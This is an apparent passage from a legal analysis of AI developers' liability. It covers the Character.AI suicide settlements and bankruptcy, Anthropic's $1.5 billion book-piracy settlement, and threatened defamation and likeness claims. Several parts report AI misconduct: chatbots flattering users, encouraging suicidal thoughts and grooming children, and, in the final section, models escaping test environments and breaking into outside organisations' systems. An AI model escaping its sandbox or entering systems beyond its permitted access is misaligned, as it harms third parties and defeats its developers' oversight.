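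The lawyers also know the settlement amounts. Jain's group helped represent Garcia and now represents families suing OpenAI. She presumably can't disclose what Garcia received, but knowing it must affect which offers she considers low. OpenAI's lawyers don't have that figure unless they learn it informally. So the claimants' side, unusually, may know more than the company about what such cases settle for.

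These settlements are weak evidence that chatbot companies will pay whenever someone dies. All five cases involved minors, so a developer whose adult user comes to harm can't infer much from them. The defendants had also lost most of their motion to dismiss in the leading case, and Google, which can afford to keep litigating, settled about seven months later.

### Causation and Google's role

The settlements also ended the best chance so far to learn how a court would decide whether a chatbot caused a suicide. Conway had to assume that Garcia's account was true. According to Tech Justice Law Project, Sewell's mental health began to decline shortly after he downloaded the app. At trial, the defendants would have looked for earlier signs of trouble and other causes, and each side would have called experts to interpret his chats and medical records.

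Garcia would also have faced the traditional rule that suicide is the person's own independent act, which ends the liability of anyone who contributed to it earlier. Courts have made exceptions, for instance when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or when the defendant's conduct left the person unable to resist the impulse. It is unknown whether an exception covers a company that builds an AI companion for teenagers. The Raines' suit against OpenAI raises the same issue.

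The claim against Google was legally more unusual. Under ordinary product law, a company that supplies a part can be liable if the part is defective or if the company played a substantial role in building it into a defective product. An investor that only provides money is normally not liable. Google's denial closely matched this test. Its spokesperson told reporters that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google did not design or manage the app "or any component part of it". Conway nevertheless let Garcia go ahead with the claim that Google was liable for helping to develop the technology.

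If Garcia had proved that claim, the result would have affected companies well beyond Character.AI, since many AI start-ups depend on a large technology company for computing power, models or money. Google may have settled to avoid discovery about its dealings with the founders, or to avoid the bad publicity of a trial over a child's death, so the settlement doesn't show that it would have lost. Lawyers for other families have since tried the same theory. In December 2025 the law firm Edelson sued OpenAI over the killing of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman by her son, whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly strengthened. Edelson (2026) says it was the first wrongful death case against a chatbot maker to name Microsoft, OpenAI's long-time backer, as a defendant.

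### The order in the cases against OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI three months after Conway's order, and many families have followed. Tech Justice Law Project reports that one of its cases joined the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco on 3 February 2026. At a hearing on 24 July, the claimants' lawyers told the judge the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expected the litigation to last for years.

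By early December 2026, no reported ruling in Raine or the grouped cases had applied the Garcia order, and no trial date or settlement was public. The order's influence on OpenAI's liability is therefore still mostly a prediction. Lawyers can cite it to the judge in San Francisco, who may find Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas useful. But Conway applied Florida law, and the California judge can reach a different answer on every point. Character.AI is also an app for role-play with fictional characters, whereas people use ChatGPT for homework and tax questions as well as companionship. OpenAI could argue that it sells a general service and that the harmful conversations were a small part of what it does.

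The claimants can answer that by comparing GPT-4o with OpenAI's other models. The Star reports that the suits focus on this one version of the chatbot, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and retired in February 2026. GPT-4o tended to flatter users, and some became deeply attached to it. The other models may show that OpenAI could have used a safer design, which would be strong evidence of a defect. The focus on GPT-4o also brings the claims closer to the part of Conway's order that helps claimants, because a model's general tendency to flatter looks more like design than a single reply does.

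OpenAI has been silent on settlement and has been defending Raine for more than a year, which is some evidence that developers don't always pay once a family sues. One possible reason is the number of cases. Character Technologies and Google could end five suits with one round of talks, whereas OpenAI would be settling the first of 50 or more, and lawyers for later families would know roughly what the first had received. Google is now in a similar position. In March 2026 Edelson filed the first wrongful death suit over Gemini, on behalf of a Florida man's father. Google can't claim to be only a backer in that case, because Gemini is its own chatbot.

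### The bankruptcy and its causes

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Character.AI explained its bankruptcy slightly differently to the public and to the court. In the public announcement, chief executive Colin Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In court papers, the company put its high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler (2026),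 in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the filings describe enormous legal costs, but also a business that would have been unsustainable even without them.

The published figures support the court papers. Adams gave them in a declaration that Koebler reported and Bot Mutiny summarised. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, together about $9.5 million a month. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

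Even with no legal bills and revenue at its peak throughout those eight months, the company would have lost about $4.2 million a month on computing and staff alone. The rest of the loss came from revenue below the peak and from all other costs, including legal ones. The published figures don't separate these, so legal bills could have been a large part of the loss.

Character.AI's financial problems were hard to fix because every reply uses computing power, so costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS points out in *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Garcia told the Senate that users spent more than two hours a day on the app on average, which she presented as a sign that it was manipulative. That much use was also very expensive for a company whose subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month.

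Litigation may still have harmed Character Technologies in ways that wouldn't appear in its legal bills. In 2025, under pressure from families and regulators, the company stopped open-ended chat for users under 18, which probably drove some customers away. Investors may also have been unwilling to fund a company facing an unknown number of injury claims. OpenAI also loses a lot of money and faces more of these suits, yet investors keep funding it, so claims alone don't cut a company off from capital. But Character Technologies was already weak. According to *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (Stenlund, 2026), it also blamed its troubles on Google, which had recruited its founders instead of investing in the business. Google recruited them in August 2024, before Garcia sued.

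### Disney's bid

The lawsuits seem to have affected how the company was sold more than whether it failed. Someone who buys a whole company normally takes on its legal liabilities, but a buyer in a bankruptcy sale can take selected assets "free and clear" of claims. Those claims stay with the old company, and the claimants compete for whatever money the sale raises. Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, relays a Wired report that Disney had asked the company to file for bankruptcy for this reason.

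The dates are consistent with that report. In the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company discloses a services agreement with Disney from 18 September, more than three weeks before it filed. Disney then offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. By early November, Disney had hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, including the former chief executive. Stenlund reports that Disney expected to pay them $180 million over three years.

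That is nine times the price of the licence. The difference matters to anyone with a claim against the company, because the licence fee goes to the bankrupt company and its creditors, while the $180 million goes to the employees. Much of the $180 million presumably pays for future work, so creditors didn't lose the whole amount. Still, if Disney had simply bought the company, more of the money might have been available to injured users. Attorneys general from 41 states argued that the hiring had made the company less attractive to other bidders. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog also objected to the process.

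The judge let the sale go ahead despite these objections, but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. The court can consider the releases separately.

### The states' filings and the auction

State attorneys general, some of whom had already investigated or sued the company, entered the case two days after it began. On 14 October they told the court that "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" had to be part of any sale (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Their notice reserved the right to object later and did not ask for a ruling.

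Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia then set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its user data. On 5 November the company filed its proposed contract for selling assets outside Disney's licence. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract contained none of the nine. The contract also excluded investigations by attorneys general from its definition of a "material adverse effect", its measure of a serious problem on the seller's side, so a buyer who signed it accepted in advance that the states might pursue the business.

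Late in November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the planned sale of the Character.AI platform. The company held chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Sale*, 2026). The states argued that the company had promised not to sell users' personal information, and that the buyer would have no duty to delete data when users asked. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only known bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when the company chose it. The judge accepted it as lead bidder after it named its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). At the states' urging, the court had also appointed an ombudsman to review how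 the sale would affect users' privacy.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction on 1 December. Bidding opened at $10 million and ended at $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration that brought the winning bid to more than $32 million. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder at $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale and Disney's licence still needed the judge's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

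The company made that concession on children's data before the judge ruled on the sale, most likely because the states had objected loudly on this point. The ombudsman may have pressed for it too, and a buyer that wants to keep the app running has little use for the private chats of minors who can no longer chat freely there. The states lost on the bidding rules, but they seem to have got part of what they wanted on the data without a ruling.

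### Who paid the families

The reported filings don't show this, and later ones may not either. A bankrupt company has to list its larger payments to creditors in the 90 days before it filed, in this case from mid-July 2026. The period for finalising Garcia's settlement ended in early April. If the company paid around then, the payment won't be on that list. It also has to list lawsuits from the previous year, but the form doesn't require it to say what it paid to end them.

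With losses of this size, Character Technologies was unlikely to have paid very large sums. Google could easily have afforded any plausible amount, and insurers may have covered part of it. I can't reliably estimate who paid how much. Other developers can't either, so they can't tell whether these settlements are a warning to small companies, to their backers or to their insurers.

Families who had not settled before October are in a much worse position. The bankruptcy pauses their suits against the company, and injured people generally rank with the other unsecured creditors. The two sales would bring in about $44.7 million in cash, but the company owes more than $50 million, and bankruptcy costs are paid first. Unless the company has substantial cash or insurance left, it is close to judgment-proof, meaning it has too little to pay for the harm it may have caused.

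The pause doesn't normally protect other defendants, so these families can still sue Google and the founders. To recover from Google, they would have to prove the claim that Conway allowed to proceed in May 2025, which no court has decided since.

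## Public settlements as a price for later claims: authors against Anthropic

The sums in the Character.AI settlements are secret, so other developers can't use them to price a claim. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, settled a copyright suit on public terms. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the owners of 482,460 books, or about $3,100 a book. No court decided that the owners deserved this amount, but lawyers in later cases can use it as a starting point.

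### Why the terms are public

Three authors filed *Bartz v. Anthropic* in federal court in San Francisco in August 2024. It was a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim. Most class members take no part in the negotiations, but a settlement ends their claims too unless they opt out in time. They need to know the terms to decide whether to opt out. A judge also has to approve the deal, a duty that Sale discusses in an article on judges as "gatekeepers".

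The judge first gives the settlement preliminary approval. An administrator then notifies the class members, who can file a claim, object or opt out. After a hearing, the judge decides whether the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate", considering the strength of the claims, the cost and risk of continuing the case, how much evidence the lawyers had seen when they made the deal, and how the members reacted.

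Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026). She compared the settlement with the risks of continuing the case and found it good enough, without estimating what a jury would have awarded.

Judges often approve class settlements partly because the class's own lawyers recommend them, even though the lawyers' fee depends on the deal. *Judges! Stop Deferring to Class-Action Lawyers* criticises this habit. Martínez-Olguín cited the opinion of "excellent counsel" that the result was fair, but she did not defer to them on their fee, which she cut to $101.6 million from the $187.5 million they had requested.

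### The ruling of June 2025

Anthropic bought printed books and scanned them, and it downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, including Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It kept the scans and the downloads in a permanent digital library.

Judge William Alsup, who handled the case before Martínez-Olguín, ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also accepted the scanning of purchased books as a way to save space. He did not accept the pirated copies, and left them for a trial. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, he wrote that "creating a permanent, general-purpose library was not itself a fair use", and noted that Anthropic could have bought the books or got access to them lawfully.

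The ruling bound no other court, but it was mostly good news for Anthropic, because the company's business depends on training and the remaining claim concerned only how it had obtained some of its files.

### Why Anthropic settled after winning on training

On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a class, allowing the three authors to pursue the piracy claim for everyone who met the class definition. The definition covered books with a standard commercial identification number whose owners had registered the copyright in time. Excluding duplicates and unregistered books reduced the count from seven million files to 482,460 works.

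Timely registration lets an owner claim statutory damages without proving financial loss. The jury picks an amount for each work from a range that Congress set. The table applies the main points in that range to the whole list.

| Basis | Per work | For 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum, also the most common award | $750 | $362 million |
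| The settlement, before fees and costs | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum if the infringement was not wilful | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Suppose the three authors had owned ten of these books between them. Without a class, they could have won at most $1.5 million in statutory damages. Certification raised that maximum almost 50,000-fold, although the evidence about what Anthropic had done was the same.

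A small chance of a very large award was enough to justify the $1.5 billion settlement. If Anthropic had been certain to lose at trial, and the jury had chosen either the $750 minimum or the $150,000 maximum per work, a 1.6% chance of the maximum would have brought the average cost to $1.5 billion. The company's actual position was better, since it might have won or the jury might have chosen an amount in between. A court might also have reduced the verdict, because judges have warned that an enormous statutory award to a large class may violate the defendant's right to due process. But an award near the top of the range could have ruined the company, and few boards would accept even a small chance of that.

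Before settling, Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to review the class certification immediately and to postpone the trial, which Alsup had set for 1 December. Daily Journal's *Anthropic reaches settlement in landmark copyright class action* reports that Anthropic accused him of "rushing" the case before he retired, and warned that his order "sounds the death knell of the litigation". Lawyers use that phrase when certification raises the stakes so much that a defendant has to settle regardless of the merits.

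The two sides signed a term sheet in August, when the Ninth Circuit had all the written arguments but had not ruled. The authors' lawyers also had reason to hurry. If the appeals court had reversed the class certification, nearly every class member would have had to sue alone or get nothing. The range of amounts both sides would have accepted was therefore probably very wide, and the $1.5 billion reflects their attitudes to a few months of procedural risk as well as the strength of the claim.

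The settlement also meant that no appeals court would review Alsup's ruling on training in this case. Anthropic kept a favourable opinion that other judges can cite, and avoided a verdict on the part it had lost. A company choosing its precedents in the way Galanter described would have wanted the same outcome.

### What the payment covers

The class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including past training on them. They kept any claims about Claude's output and about anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. Owners of books not on the list gave up nothing. A judge rejected a much earlier settlement over Google's scanning of books because it would have released future claims, a problem the Bartz lawyers avoided.

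The $1.5 billion settlement does not license Anthropic to use the books in future. The company must destroy the pirated files and any copies that came from them, unless the law requires it to preserve them. An author could still sue if Claude reproduced their book at length.

Anthropic gets none of the money back if owners fail to claim it. By 16 April 2026 they had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, which is a very high rate for a class action. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* relays the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that about $1.378 billion remained after fees and costs, or $3,127 for each claimed work. If owners had claimed every work on the list, the figure would have been about $2,855. If a publisher still holds the rights, it and the author normally split the payment equally. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21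 million.

The court received 54 objections or comments, and Martínez-Olguín overruled every objection. Many concerned the amount. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reports that some authors consider $3,100 a title small compensation for what they see as a large and continuing threat from AI companies. Martínez-Olguín replied that objectors who pointed to the statutory maximum had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial. Other objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit sources in Claude's answers or stop training on scanned books. She held that those requests went beyond the settlement.

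Three appeals followed in August 2026. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two came from law firms that wanted a share of the legal fees. Those two would not change what the owners get. In the third, a class member complained about the size of the payments, the fees and the exclusion of unregistered books. The Ninth Circuit could in principle use that appeal to make binding law on when a judge may approve such a settlement. It would have no reason to decide whether training on books, or keeping pirated ones, is fair use.

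The appeals don't seem to have delayed the payments for long. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced in November that the first payments, about 70% of each award, would probably go out in the week of the 23rd. The rest will follow once Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund, due in September 2027.

### How a settlement becomes a benchmark

Depoorter (2010) argued in *Law in the Shadow of Bargaining* that the selective spread of information about settlements is a bigger problem than their secrecy, which is the usual complaint. News of settlements spreads by word of mouth among lawyers, and through specialist reporters, professional associations and the press. According to the abstract, which MM reprinted in *Did You Hear About The Settlement Where…?*, news spreads further when a settlement pays more than the claim was worth at trial. Trial lawyers then treat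 that high payment as the minimum for the next case, and their clients become reluctant to accept less than others got.

Some of his evidence comes from a survey of lawyers, which Glover (2012) summarises in *The Federal Rules of Civil Settlement*. Of the lawyers surveyed, 65% agreed that it helps to mention favourable settlements in similar cases when they are before a judge at a settlement conference. A majority also believed that judges know the settlement trends in their districts. These answers show that lawyers hear about settlements and use them in argument. They don't show that later defendants pay more as a result, which is the part of the theory that matters most for expected liability.

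Glover argues that because so few cases reach trial, lawyers increasingly treat earlier settlements as "precedent", so whatever distorted the first deal carries over into the next. The Bartz figure of $3,100 a book, for example, depends on a trial date less than four months away, a huge class, and a defendant that could raise $1.5 billion. A developer that had done the same thing but faced a single author and a distant trial would have had little reason to pay that much. If it did so because the figure is famous, the payment would partly reflect Anthropic's circumstances instead of the developer's own.

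The distortion can also push offers down. Glover describes the software that insurers use to value injury claims. Critics found that the databases behind one widely used program, Colossus, left out jury verdicts and high settlements as anomalies but often included verdicts in which the claimant got nothing. Which settlements become benchmarks therefore depends a good deal on who keeps the records. In Bartz, neither side controls the records, because the court published the terms and every later claimant can find them.

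Settlement benchmarks also work unusually well in copyright cases. A price per work carries over easily from one case to another because the same statutory range of damages applies to every book or song whose owner registered in time. Injury claims have no similar range. Even if the Character.AI families had published what they received, a lawyer for another family would have had to adjust the amount for the child's age, the evidence of causation and the state's law on damages.

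Depoorter also suggested that judges and juries may see settlement trends as a standard of what is right. Press coverage of Bartz shows how that might begin. The two sides negotiated the total, and the judges only had to find it acceptable, but JURIST reported that Alsup "ruled" that the payout would be $3,000 a book, and the headline on Veltman's article calls the settlement a "ruling". A juror in a later case who remembers such a headline could easily believe that a court had set the price.

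### Whether later claims followed the price

Claimants have used the Bartz settlement's figure of $3,000 a work, mostly to argue that it is too low. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and several other authors sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, and chose not to bring a class action. They pointed out in their complaint that the Bartz settlement would pay only 2% of the statutory maximum. In January 2026 music publishers brought a new suit against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs. They put the possible damages at over $3 billion, which corresponds to the statutory maximum of $150,000 a song. At $3,000 a song, the total would be about $60 million.

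An opening demand is a poor guide to what a claimant will accept, so these suits are weak evidence against the benchmark. Decisions to opt out are better evidence, because an owner who leaves the class gives up a nearly certain payment and should do so only if the claim seems worth more. The administrator received valid and timely opt-outs for 1,802 works, or 0.4% of the list, and Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers who had opted out have since sued. For them the settlement works as a floor, as Depoorter would predict. Most owners stayed in, but not necessarily because they thought the price was right, since suing alone is expensive and many people ignore legal notices.

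Anthropic opposed late opt-outs, evidently because it did not want to find out what the claims of owners who left would cost, and the court allowed only two. The fund stays the same size whether or not an owner leaves, so each departure saves the company nothing and exposes it to another suit.

The music industry's lawsuits against Suno and Udio, two companies whose software generates songs, are the obvious place to look for later prices. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with both companies the following month. The announcements gave no sums. The deals also included licences for new services, so even a published total would have been hard to divide between past copying and future use. Nobody outside the deals can tell whether the Bartz figure influenced them.

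The theory is therefore half confirmed in this field. Lawyers cite the price, and some claimants hold out for more, but there is no good public evidence that amounts have moved towards $3,000 a work. Better evidence may come, since dozens of AI copyright suits were still in the courts when Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement. The most useful evidence will come from cases whose facts differ from those of Bartz. A defendant that pirated registered books and faces a certified class might well pay a similar amount without any benchmark, because the statutory range is the same. The influence of Bartz would be much easier to see if a company that had bought its books paid $3,000 a work to end a claim over training.

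### How licences can narrow fair use

A company worried about such claims can buy licences instead. In his 2007 article *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, the law professor James Gibson argued that cautious decisions like this can change the law.

His argument depends on how courts decide fair use, partly by considering the effect of the copying on the potential market for the work. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its training is fair use, and that losing would cost it $100 million. Its expected loss is $20 million, so it buys a licence for $5 million that it probably doesn't need. Other developers do the same, and soon there is a market in training licences. The next developer that copies without paying has deprived owners of a fee they could have collected. A judge who counts the lost fee as harm is less likely to find fair use. If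 the developer's chance of winning drops to 60%, a licence is worth up to $40 million to it, and still more companies will buy one, even though no legislature or appeals court has decided that training requires permission.

The standard reply is that this reasoning is circular. Every unlicensed use costs the owner the fee for that use, so if the lost fee always counted as harm, it would weigh against every fair use defence. A federal appeals court in New York recognised this problem in 1994, when it ruled against the oil company Texaco over photocopied journal articles. It counted only lost fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In Bartz, Alsup held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market in licences for AI training. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the same theory as circular in a suit by authors against Meta.

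Those two decisions show that judges can refuse to follow Gibson's loop, but both are only trial-court rulings. In February 2025 a Delaware judge did count harm to a potential market for AI training data when he ruled for Thomson Reuters against the start-up Ross Intelligence, which appealed. The Texaco test doesn't fully solve the problem either, because each new licence makes it harder to argue that a market is unlikely to develop. Gibson's concern therefore seems well founded for AI, though the loop isn't inevitable.

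The Bartz settlement itself should add little evidence of such a market, because it pays for past copying, mainly from pirate sites, and gives no permission for future use. The Suno and Udio deals are stronger evidence because the record companies sold permission for future services. A developer arguing fair use has reason to watch its competitors' licences more closely than the size of their settlements.

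### What the price rewards

For a company collecting books to train on, buying them looks much cheaper than pirating them. If a printed copy costs $30, buying one of each book on the Bartz list would cost about $14.5 million, plus scanning, and under Alsup's ruling the company could then train on them. Anthropic paid roughly 100 times as much to settle the claims over the pirated versions. The comparison would change if an appeals court held that training needs a licence, but it's hard to think of a likely ruling that would make piracy cheaper.

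The incentive applies only to how developers obtain their data. Anthropic represented in the settlement that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If that is true, destroying the files did not change Claude. The settlement also does not require Anthropic to test its models, restrict what they say or fix their faults. Developers can avoid this kind of claim by keeping good purchase records, without spending more on safety. A chatbot trained entirely on purchased books can still encourage a user's suicidal thoughts, and its developer would face the same injury claim as a developer that had pirated the books.

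## Claims threatened or possible but never filed

Many grievances against AI developers never become lawsuits. Sometimes the developer concedes after a lawyer's letter, and sometimes a person or company with a plausible claim doesn't pursue it. Neither sets a public price like the $3,100 a book in Anthropic's settlement, but both affect what developers expect to have to pay for.

### Why a company may give in to a claim it would beat

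Suppose a man's lawyer writes to an AI developer about a false statement its chatbot makes about him. The company thinks there is a 10% chance he will sue. A lawsuit would cost $500,000 to defend, with a 10% chance of losing another $2 million. The expected cost of the threat is 10% × ($500,000 + 10% × $2 million) = $70,000. Blocking the disputed output costs $5,000, so the company blocks it, even though it would probably win in court.

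Most of the $70,000 is legal fees, so the expected cost would still be $50,000 even if the claim were hopeless. With the original figures, blocking is cheaper whenever the chance of a suit is above about 0.7%. The company therefore mainly needs to judge how likely the man is to sue, which depends on his money and determination as well as on the law.

A developer that gives in to a demand letter can attract more of them. A fix that costs this little is still worth making for each letter, unless most of the new senders would never sue. Ignoring a letter can also hurt the developer, as it may hurt Google in Starbuck's suit.

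### Brian Hood and the names ChatGPT would not print

As an executive at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, Brian Hood discovered and reported that the company was bribing foreign officials. By early 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, and ChatGPT was telling users that he had gone to prison for the bribery. Prakash (2023) reported in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* that Hood wanted to bring what could have been the first defamation case over the chatbot's output.

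Hood later told The Courier what happened next. His lawyers sent a "concerns notice", the usual first step in an Australian defamation claim. OpenAI first ignored it, then denied responsibility after several reminders, pointing to a disclaimer on its website. Hood was also telling his story to the press. OpenAI then corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error when anyone asked about him.

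Hood never sued, mainly because a trial would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars. The correction had also reduced the damages he could expect. Wilding (2024), in *Test case tanks*, adds that he would have had trouble proving that many people had seen the false statement.

Accounts differ on whether this was a settlement. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) calls it one because Hood's lawyer confirmed that OpenAI had agreed to remove the false content. Hood, in remarks that Gizmodo Australia relayed, said only that "the matter was completed" and that he had not gone to court.

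In November 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer", and they soon found other names that stopped it too. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five that still did so in early December: Hood, the American law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert. The filter checked the model's output before users saw it. Ars Technica had first encountered the block on Hood's name in mid-2023, and inferred that complaints about false output probably explained the other blocks too.

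That explanation is convincing for Hood, although bad publicity may have influenced OpenAI as much as the legal threat did. The evidence on the other names is thin. Turley had complained publicly about an invented harassment scandal, but said that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* argues that no one knows the cause. It points out that Zittrain had not complained, and that Scorza had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. Mark Walters was suing OpenAI at the time, yet ChatGPT printed his name, perhaps because he never asked for a retraction.

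OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake. According to Deccan Herald, a spokesperson said of the others only that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy.

### Scarlett Johansson and the Sky voice

In September 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the actor Scarlett Johansson to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. OpenAI launched five other voices that month, including one called Sky. Altman approached Johansson again on 10 May 2024, three days before OpenAI introduced its GPT-4o model. Around the launch he posted the word "her", the title of a 2013 film in which Johansson plays an AI assistant. Many people thought Sky sounded like that character.

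Johansson said that her lawyers wrote two letters asking how OpenAI had made the voice, Sky, and that OpenAI then "reluctantly agreed" to take it down (Gerut, 2024, *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*). According to the timeline in OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), talks with her team began on 15 May and the company paused Sky on 19 May "out of respect for her concerns".

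Both sides therefore agree that her objection led to the change, but they disagree about whether the law had much to do with it. The letters asked for information, so they were milder than an ordinary demand letter, but OpenAI's lawyers would have understood that a lawsuit might follow if her lawyers disliked the answer. OpenAI paused the voice before she made her public statement, so the outcry over that statement can't have caused the pause.

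Commentators disagreed about Johansson's chances in court. In 1988 a federal appeals court had ruled for the singer Bette Midler after Ford hired an impersonator to sing in an advertisement. An expert interviewed by Georgetown University saw no strong legal argument for OpenAI, especially since it had negotiated with Johansson first. Above the Law (2024) argued that she would have difficulty winning, because Midler's case was about an endorsement, while Sky was part of the product.

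OpenAI also had better evidence than the public first knew. The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* reports that the company hired the actor who voiced Sky months before Altman contacted Johansson, and that the actor's natural voice sounds identical to Sky. Altman's post and his last-minute approach to Johansson would still have been awkward to explain to a jury.

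OpenAI lost little by pausing Sky, one of its five voices, but the woman who recorded it may have lost more. OpenAI had said it would keep paying its voice actors for as long as it used their voices, so the pause may have ended her payments, even though no court had found that she or OpenAI had imitated anyone.

### Disney's letter to Character.AI

In September 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop offering chatbots based on Disney characters. Axios obtained the letter, and its *Scoop* (2025) reports that Disney alleged copyright and trademark violations. Disney also cited a report by two advocacy groups, which had found the app's chatbots grooming and manipulating accounts registered to children. It threatened to use "all necessary means" unless Character.AI confirmed in writing that it would stop. A year later, Disney bid for a licence to Character.AI's technology.

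The cause of the change is clearer here than in the other two cases, because a Character.AI spokesperson said the takedown was a response to Disney's request. The takedown was incomplete at first. Synnistry's *What Disney’s Cease and Desist Means for Character.AI* reports that users could still find Hannah Montana in early October.

Disney's claim was also fairly strong. In *Infringement Through Imitation*, Herrera (2026) describes the law as unsettled but concludes that character chatbots most likely infringe copyright, and that the platform should be liable instead of the user. The threat was credible because Disney had sued two other AI companies, Midjourney and MiniMax, in the previous four months. If the chance of a suit in the earlier example were 90% and the company's chance of losing were 60%, the expected cost would rise from $70,000 to $1.53 million.

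The letter relied partly on evidence of harm to children, but removing the characters mainly protected Disney's property. Until Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors later that year, children could still talk to equally manipulative characters that no film studio owned.

### AI models that entered outside systems in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude had entered the real systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. Meta and Google have disclosed similar intrusions.

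The organisations in Anthropic's cases could hardly have complained earlier. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two it had reached by late July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic was helping both deal with the effects and was still trying to contact the third. By September it had notified all affected parties, according to its assessment of the four incidents. The July report doesn't mention compensation, and it is unclear whether any of these organisations has asked for it.

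If they did sue, they could quote Anthropic's own reports. In July the company wrote that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the incidents, which bears directly on whether it took reasonable care. In September it described its models' behaviour as reckless, but that description is less useful to a claimant than it sounds, because a court would judge the company's conduct rather than the models'.

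Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, applies to a company whose AI agent broke into a system without instructions. The statute requires intent, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that no court has decided how to establish intent when a program carried out the intrusion. Private plaintiffs must usually also show at least $5,000 in losses, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion.

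Negligence is the likelier basis for a suit. The developer would argue that it could not have foreseen what its model did, but each new disclosure weakens that defence. A California law, AB 316, stops developers from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. They can still argue that someone else shares the fault, and Meta has already attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models.

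An organisation that sues may also hurt itself. Anthropic has not named the organisations whose systems its models entered, and a lawsuit would normally reveal the name of the one suing. Its customers would learn that an intruder had got in by basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and those whose data Claude had reached might sue the organisation.

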